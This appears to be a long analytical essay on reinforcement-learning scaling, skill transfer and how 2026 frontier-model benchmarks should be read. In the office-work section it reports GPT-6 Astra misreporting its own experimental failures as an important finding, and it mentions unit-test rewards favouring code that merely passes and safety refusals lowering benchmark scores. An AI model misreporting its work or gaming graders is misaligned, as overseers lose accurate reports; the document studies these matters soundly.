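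Ord's best guess is that RL succeeds despite this because it teaches a few skills deeply. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing agents, which became far better than people at single games, although training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. He therefore expects new models to surprise their makers less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did with abilities they weren't trained to have.

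The transfer experiments support him only in part, since skills did carry over between similar business programs. A little information can also have wide effects. Clay and colleagues' Qwen2-7B produced the film quotation 3.5% of the time before RL, and singling out a behaviour that common takes only about 5 bits ($\log_2(1/0.035) \approx 4.8$). Strengthening a habit such as checking one's edits may take similarly few bits, and the habit could help with many kinds of work. A country's tax rules contain far more information, so RL is a slow way to teach a model facts it missed in pre-training.

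### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

Later that month, Ord estimated how much extra RL compute improves performance. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used to think about each answer. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI had removed their numbers, but Ord judged that each covered about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more thinking raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from roughly 33% to 66%.

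The line for RL compute is about half as steep as the line for thinking compute. Ord infers that RL needs twice as many factors of ten to produce the same gain, so moving from 20% to 80% accuracy would take 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more thinking compute. A chart from the launch of o3 is consistent with this, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased about 10,000-fold. But both charts come from one company and cover competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Improvement might be slower on an office task with vaguer grading criteria, or faster on a skill the base model already partly has.

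By the same rule, ten times as much RL improves a model about as much as letting it think three times as long, since $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. Ord finds this in OpenAI's comparisons of models at different answer lengths, where o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times as much RL. On two other tests, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, and the models may differ in other ways.

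Ord then compares RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step by thinking longer takes about 1,000 times more compute per answer. Doubling the number of factors of ten once more gives

$$10^2 \text{ pre-training} \;\approx\; 10^3 \text{ thinking} \;\approx\; 10^6 \text{ RL}.$$

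This is the least secure part of the argument, and Ord calls it an educated guess. It combines a slope read from unlabelled charts with an exchange rate measured on other systems, so small errors in the inputs change the result a lot. If RL needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as thinking, instead of twice as many, the estimated increase in RL compute would be about 30,000-fold instead of a million-fold.

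RL also made longer chains of thought useful. In one early comparison that Ord examined, the RL-trained model could make good use of a chain of thought about 30 times longer than the base model's, and most of the improvement came from that extra length. Unlike the laboratory's one-time training cost, the extra length adds to what customers pay for every answer.

### The price of ten times more RL

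Early increases in RL cost little because RL was a tiny part of training. If RL compute is a fraction $f$ of pre-training compute, multiplying it by ten multiplies total training compute by

$$\frac{1 + 10f}{1 + f}.$$

| RL compute compared with pre-training | Total training compute after ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 3.75% | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
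| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

The second row corresponds to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that RL compute had caught up with pre-training compute, which puts that model in the fourth row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He expected perhaps one more jump from a further tenfold increase in RL compute, and then an end to cheap scaling. Once RL and pre-training use equal compute, a millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total training cost by about 500,000.

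A tenfold increase in RL compute can still pay for itself at the higher price. Suppose a laboratory has spent $100 million on pre-training and $100 million on RL. Ten times as much RL costs another $900 million and, by Ord's rule, brings the same gain as tripling the thinking behind every answer. If the laboratory expects to spend $450 million running the model for customers, tripling the thinking also adds $900 million. A laboratory that expects to spend more than $450 million would save money by doing the extra RL instead.

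### Curves fitted to training runs

Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, measured the returns directly in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that a model's average pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the RL compute, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper. In one set of fits to their best training method, $B$ was about 2. Suppose $B$ is 2, the pass rate starts at 21% and the ceiling is 61%. The model then passes 41% of the time at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 53% at twice that compute, 59% at four times and just under 61% at ten times, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

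The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, fitted the curve to its performance over the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and closely predicted its performance over the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. The base model mattered even more. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute, so better pre-training increased the improvement from each unit of RL compute.

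With $B$ at 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times as much compute. Ord's 10,000-fold estimate, fitted to a similar curve running from 0% to 100%, would imply a $B$ of about 0.3. The two results describe different situations. Khatri and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on the same 53,000 or so problems, so it quickly reached a fairly low ceiling. They also left out the earliest part of training when fitting the curve. A laboratory that reaches such a ceiling can add tasks, change the algorithm or start from a stronger base model, so its progress then depends on much more than RL compute.

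They also measured the pass rate on problems from the same collection as the training set. In runs with small batches, this score kept rising after results on other tests had stalled. A smooth curve can therefore show steady progress on problems like those used in training after the model has stopped improving on others.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested predictions on other kinds of task as well. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They then compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale,

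$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute and each doubling adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps the two were often nearly indistinguishable. When the researchers continued to step 350, using almost twice the compute, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicts. Forecasts worked well for mathematics and much less well for programming and planning.

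Observing a single doubling of compute isn't enough to tell which curve will hold over the next tenfold increase, let alone the millionfold increase in Ord's argument. If the S-shaped curve is right and the methods and tasks stay fixed, additional compute will eventually yield even less improvement than he expects.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a reason for the levelling off. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 attempts, though the base model might have produced it given more attempts. If RL works mainly by making good strategies more likely, its gains must shrink as the model comes to choose them nearly every time.

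### Ord's forecast and the progress of 2026

Models kept improving quickly in 2026, many of them without enormous training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better methods.

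Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply points out that the figure covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even so, the figure is lower than outsiders had expected. In a March 2025 statement preserved on Willison's blog, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a $10^{26}$ model but that future models would be much bigger.

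These numbers fit Ord's claim that adding RL compute is an expensive way to improve a model. They count against his conclusion that more expensive compute would slow progress, because laboratories learned to get more from the compute they had. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run in December 2026 achieves as much as one eight times larger did when Ord was writing. That is more than the 5.5-fold increase he thought would make the next step in RL so costly.

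The efficiency estimate is rough and does not isolate RL. Epoch AI's method compares models' capabilities with their training compute and attributes to software the improvement that compute cannot explain. The best guess in an article in Epoch AI's newsletter is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. According to the article, too little data on post-training compute is public to work out a trend.

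"Algorithmic progress" also includes much of what laboratories learn about RL. Epoch's definition of software progress covers both the change from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models and better environments. *My picture of the present in AI* contains a guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, but it counts spending on data separately, so an improved RL algorithm would count as algorithmic progress and a purchased spreadsheet environment would not. Kaplan's statement therefore doesn't establish how much RL contributed.

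### Gains that came from pre-training

Ord had also assumed that pre-training had stalled. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had used about ten times more compute than its predecessor, and OpenAI soon retired it. But in November 2026 OpenAI published figures that suggest pre-training had not stalled. They show pre-training loss, measured before any RL, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the same data as evidence that pre-training never reached a plateau. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the improvement may have been smaller on other subjects.

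Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pre-training. His colleagues' work supports this for one ability. Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pre-training. When a 2026 model solves a hard problem with little visible reasoning, RL may therefore account for less of that success than it did with o1, which wrote out long solutions.

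Older models show that post-training can also improve capability a great deal while pre-training hardly changes. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by Claude of Kaplan's article, lists pre-training losses of about 0.90 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose scores on Anthropic's capability index were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. RL was the main known difference between GPT-4o and the two o-series models, although those models also reasoned for longer, and supervised fine-tuning may have changed too.

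No such comparison is available for the strongest models of 2026, because several things changed at once. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than earlier models and was markedly more capable. RL may explain part of the gain in capability, but it cannot explain the lower loss, which the company measures before RL begins.

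Even complete data might not cleanly separate the gains from RL and pre-training. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a stronger base model gained more from the same RL, so some of the improvement depended on the combination of the two. A laboratory could measure RL's contribution by applying the RL methods of 2024 and 2026 to the same 2026 base model with equal compute. It could then repeat the comparison on a 2024 base model to see how much the result depends on pre-training.

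### Whether better environments speed up progress

Better environments might make up for the weak returns on compute. In 2025, some people argued that AI labs had scaled up RL on poor environments, and that capabilities would leap once good ones arrived. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed. He expected environments to improve a great deal, but thought that labs had been improving them all along and that those improvements had already produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. On this view, further improvement would sustain the existing trend rather than push progress above it.

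He argues that a steady rise in capability is the sum of many advances, each of which feels enormous to the people working on it, and that progress would slow without new ones. He counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning and possibly generative pre-training. He thinks RL and reasoning models probably pushed progress somewhat above trend in 2025, but by less than those breakthroughs did.

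One objection is that laboratories had only just begun to take environment quality seriously, so the gains were still to come. Greenblatt answers that the money and staff for better environments would come from other projects that were probably almost as useful. Laboratories shift priorities constantly, and the trend already reflects this. The answer is weaker if environments were badly neglected, since moving resources to them could then bring unusually large gains. Greenblatt accepts that possibility but saw little public evidence for it.

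Another objection is that models might soon build good environments for themselves, giving laboratories a nearly unlimited supply. Greenblatt guessed that this was about three years away and expected the effect to grow gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones alone. Jeong and Yoon's 4,783 generated businesses suggest that large-scale generation arrived sooner than Greenblatt guessed, but their gain on a separate test of enterprise work was small, which gives little sign of a sudden jump.

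Progress sped up around the time that laboratories adopted RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change on its capability index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, so RL is unlikely to explain all of it. Progress sped up again in early 2026, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, or it may have used unusually large amounts of training compute, since Mythos costs about five times as much as earlier models and may be about five times larger. Models may also have begun to learn general skills for working as agents, or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers more productive.

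Of these explanations, the spread of general agent skills would count most directly against Greenblatt's argument, because it would mean that RL environments had begun to produce more than their usual share of progress. If the burst came from a larger model, his argument would be unaffected, and the burst would be partly temporary because Anthropic could not keep increasing its training compute at the same rate.

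## What the results of frontier models show about general capability

One of Todd's explanations for the burst of progress in 2026 was that models began to learn general agent skills early that year. If so, they should also have improved at tasks they had not been trained on. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because laboratories do not publish their training tasks. When a new model scores higher at drafting contracts, outsiders cannot tell from the score whether its developer bought thousands of contract tasks or whether skills carried over from spreadsheets and code.

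### How three kinds of training produce the same average

Imagine ten benchmarks, five on office work and five on other subjects such as geometry and chemistry. A model scores 40% on each of them. Three laboratories then train copies of it in different ways:

| Training | Each office benchmark | Each other benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work only, and nothing carries over | 60% | 40% | 50% |
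| Office work only, and some skill carries over | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| All ten subjects, and nothing carries over | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average score rises by ten points in all three cases. The individual scores show that the first laboratory's improvement is narrow, because its scores on five benchmarks have not changed. The third laboratory's gains are the most even and so look the most general, although no skill has transferred. Only someone who knew what the laboratories had trained on could tell that the second model had learned something general and the third had not.

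### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The best-known summary of frontier models' scores is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges about 40 benchmarks into one scale. It borrows a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

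$C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the published scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because models share some benchmarks, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if the new one gets nearly everything right on the tests the old one took.

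Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record, 169. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, those five points would raise the expected score from about 48% to 60%. An Epoch AI analysis from September found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would have risen 2.6 points in the 67 days between the two models' releases. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point.

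The scores also change after publication. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when it came out, and by late October it had 169. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the deeper problem that the size of a point depends on the statistical model, as it does with IQ. It also argues that benchmarks and AI models shape each other, so an apparent acceleration could come partly from how people measure progress.

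All three imaginary laboratories would gain the same number of ECI points if their ten benchmarks had equal difficulty and slope. A record ECI score therefore shows that a model does better across the included tests, but not how it improved. Doing better across these tests counts as progress if general capability means breadth.

### What a common factor establishes

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and nearly as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

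Much of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2025 model outscores a 2019 model on nearly every benchmark, so scores on different benchmarks rise together, much as shoe size and reading ability both increase with age among schoolchildren. Epoch AI cites release dates as a reason its correlations are high.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. This sum explains about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The article offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all. Benchmark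 scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The remaining half contained a weaker pattern, in which some models did well at agent tasks and poorly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best were all Claude models, and the five at the opposite end were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI treats the pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. It considers the laboratories' spending on RL environments stronger evidence, though they might also buy environments whose skills transfer well.

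A similar split appeared in 2026 between models of about the same age. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics and 164 on one limited to software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software engineering version. The six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress at the usual rate. The limited versions use fewer tests, so small gaps between them are weak evidence, but OpenAI's strength in mathematics and Anthropic's in code have lasted through several generations of models. If one ability determined performance on every test, a laboratory's priorities should matter less.

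Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found a single factor with another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found strong positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks, and points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities. Psychologists mostly test people who have not practised for each test. If developers trained every model on all the tested skills, and trained each generation more intensively than the last, the scores would show a strong common factor whether or not training on one skill improved another.

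### Learning unfamiliar games

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that they could not have practised, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. Outsiders don't know which tasks are unusual for a model, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to such a test. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but not the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing the game for the first time, and 100% means matching them on every level.

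Scores rose extremely fast on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79–81% | – |

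The first two figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later results, including 81.2% for Fable 5.2, come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, had reported 79% for the same model in November.

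The two setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to none.

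The test setup had hidden some of the models' existing ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, so its low score on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 puzzled its developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised the score. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues went further by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this method and no change to their weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. Opus played first, Fable played the games on which Opus scored below 80,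 and the better result was kept.

Both models used the standard setup, so the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September must have come from differences between the models. ARC Prize reports that Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the state and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This looks like the efficient learning that Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, considers the mark of intelligence.

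However, the action count excludes any practice before the game starts. A model that had practised on thousands of invented puzzle games would work out a new one quickly, as an experienced player would. Any laboratory could have studied the public games in March and built imitations for a model to practise on. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra had such practice.

Entries to ARC Prize's competition show that a system can score well without a frontier model. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) used a compressed open model on a single graphics card. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts for each game, and scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard with no weights trained on the test games. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices. On ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, Faisal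 reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7%. The previous year's competition winner had scored 24% on the private puzzles. A model that small could not draft a contract or repair a program, so a good score on ARC puzzles does not guarantee wider ability.

Epoch AI's researchers also tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game played with cards. The game is nearly a decade old, and models have been trained on a great deal of writing about it, so the researchers added its sequel, released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's, which is easier. Top human players win about 85% and 95%. The result suggests that Astra does not depend entirely on memorised advice, but the two games have much in common, so this shows transfer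 only to a similar game.

### Coding tests that wear out

Laboratories have trained models more heavily in programming than in any other skill for customers, but programming benchmarks have become less reliable. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to repair real software, and tests check the repairs. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

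Claude Fable 5 nevertheless scored 95.5% on it in June, according to Anthropic figures relayed by Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The same model scored 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* describes FrontierCode as requiring code that meets the standards of a production codebase, and lists 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. The 66-point gap between Fable's two scores doesn't measure how much practice had inflated the first, because FrontierCode's problems are also harder.

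The difference in grading may matter as much. A model trained with unit tests is rewarded for any code that passes, even if the code is clumsy or makes unnecessary changes. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October, instead grades code on whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. If RL on unit tests produced good engineering in general, a model that passes nearly all of SWE-bench Verified ought to satisfy maintainers more than half the time. But laboratories can also train on maintainers' judgements, which would make future gains on FrontierCode as hard to interpret as those on SWE-bench Verified.

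Longer projects have fewer ready-made answers to copy. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, models rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes over weeks. Some of these programs have tens of thousands of lines of code. By July, the best model had scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Office and freelance work

OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 as "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so it plainly trains its models for office work. Models now score high on tests with well-defined tasks, such as the one in *WorkBench Revisited*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

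In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing a graphic, drafting a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model got a workspace, one attempt and roughly the context a new employee would get. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

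The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable produced a chart too crowded to read, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. The researchers had already dropped a basic charting task because Fable usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

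Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee at one small research organisation, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the general index, the ECI.

One would expect this pattern if capability depended on the available graders, since a program can check a data analysis far more easily than it can judge whether an experiment was worth running. Judgement may also be harder to learn, in which case a model with real general ability would improve at it last. The two explanations predict different results once laboratories buy enough rubrics for experimental design. If capability depends on graders, models should improve at experimental design but remain poor at similar tasks without rubrics.

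The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. At the test's release, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also had better software around them, so training does not account for all of the increase. Scores for each type of project would help identify the cause. Improvement at animation, where automatic grading is difficult, would be better evidence of transfer than improvement at building web applications.

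GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields chosen for their commercial value, including chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12% when the test appeared on November 1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Safety refusals lowered both models' scores in biology and security. Astra led overall despite being weak at software engineering. Kan and colleagues also found Astra very unpleasant to work with, which they attribute to extremely heavy RL combined with poor supervised fine-tuning data.

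Frontier models can still impress people who judge generality by breadth. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition based on matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

### Security skills that Anthropic did not target

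A skill that a laboratory did not set out to teach is better evidence of transfer than one it sells. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, to find and exploit software flaws, and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Mantell and Stewart list Mythos Preview at 165 on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 162 and GPT-5.4 at 157.

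The account is plausible. To repair a bug, a programmer has to work out which input makes the program fail, and an attacker needs much of the same understanding. Both also benefit from running code, reading error messages and trying again. This resembles the transfer between similar business programs that Mehta and colleagues measured, since repairing and attacking software involve the same tools. Such transfer is weaker evidence that training on code improves legal work.

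Anthropic's phrase "not explicitly trained" also describes its aim, and the training data could still have included security work. Public code repositories contain many security fixes, and some of them probably appear in ordinary bug-fixing tasks. Pre-training data also includes published descriptions of past attacks. OpenAI raised a related concern that GPT-6 Astra's scores on exploit-writing tests may reflect exposure to known vulnerabilities. A lab could check its claim by removing security fixes from the coding tasks and training the model again.

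Later results are less useful for this purpose. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 171 on the cybersecurity index in October, but laboratories now present security as a feature of their products and have a strong incentive to train for it.

### OpenAI's mathematics results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check.

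The model could not have memorised solutions that nobody had found, so its skill extended to problems harder than those with known answers. That is further than the "leash" that Wu and colleagues described in small models would suggest. The base model might have solved the same problems given enough attempts, but nobody outside OpenAI can test this.

OpenAI has not published the model's training tasks, so the results don't show how much of its performance came from RL, stronger pre-training or time spent thinking. The company has used RL on mathematics since o1, and proof-checking software can now supply verifiable rewards for whole proofs as well as final answers. This makes mathematics one of the easiest subjects to train on directly. The results are strong evidence that a model can go from solved problems to unsolved ones within a subject, but they provide little evidence about whether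 training on expense reports helped.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers argue that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. GPT-5.6 Sol at first seemed to contradict this, since it could solve an open mathematical problem but failed at simple games. It did better at the games once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves. Shared abilities would favour the "deep" explanation, but the same laboratories could also have trained planning and memory in both mathematics and games.

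### Tests that would separate the explanations

The easiest remedy is to test models on secret tasks. An independent group could write new office tasks in the style of a public benchmark, keep them private, and compare the scores. A model that drops from 90% on the public tasks to 60% on equally hard secret ones has probably benefited from training on the test or close copies of it. If the model scores about the same on both, memorised answers don't explain its public score, although the laboratory may still have bought thousands of tasks of the same type to train it on.

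Testing models in new domains would address that possibility. After a model is trained, researchers could invent an accounting package with its own commands and rules, then count how many worked examples the model needs before it can close a month's books. Running the same test on last year's model would show whether the newer one learns from fewer examples. The rules would have to be very different from those of existing software, or the test would only measure familiarity with similar products. Researchers would also need a new package for each generation of models, since a laboratory could train on the old one once it became known.

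The most direct test is to train two copies of the same base model, one with all the RL environments and one without the spreadsheet environments, then test both on spreadsheets and contracts. Only a laboratory can do this with a frontier model. Suppose the first copy scores 60% on spreadsheets and 47% on contracts, and the second scores 45% on both. The spreadsheet environments would have added 15 points to the trained skill and 2 to the untrained one, a transfer ratio of 0.13.

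If the second copy gets less training, the first may do better on contracts because of the extra compute. If the laboratory replaces the missing training with new coding tasks, those may help with contracts too. A reasonable compromise would be to spend the same compute on more attempts at the tasks both copies share. A third copy with no replacement training would show how much this choice matters.

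Detecting small effects also requires large tests. With 200 contract tasks, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two models scoring near 50% by about five points, so a two-point gain would be indistinguishable from noise. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 5,000 tasks, or fewer if both models attempt the same tasks and mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. At $2,000 each, 5,000 tasks would cost $10 million, about 1% of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year.

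## Whether training task by task can cover the economy without learning on the job

Even if skills carry over only to similar work, a lab could build a broad model by training each valuable skill directly. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that this leads to general AI, because people learn many of their skills after they start a job. A new accountant learns which spreadsheet the finance director trusts and which supplier always invoices late, and no training course covers either. Learning on the job, or continual learning, means that a model gains lasting skills from such experience after deployment.

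### Dwarkesh's dilemma

In December 2025, Dwarkesh put a dilemma to people who expect general AI within a few years and also welcome the growth of RL. It has three premises:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they will not.
2. If they will, training them on each skill in advance is pointless.
3. If they will not, general AI is not near.

So either the training is pointless or general AI is not near. He points out that people don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use. He sees the same problem in robotics. A person with very little practice can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. But the software doesn't learn as a person does, so developers still have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

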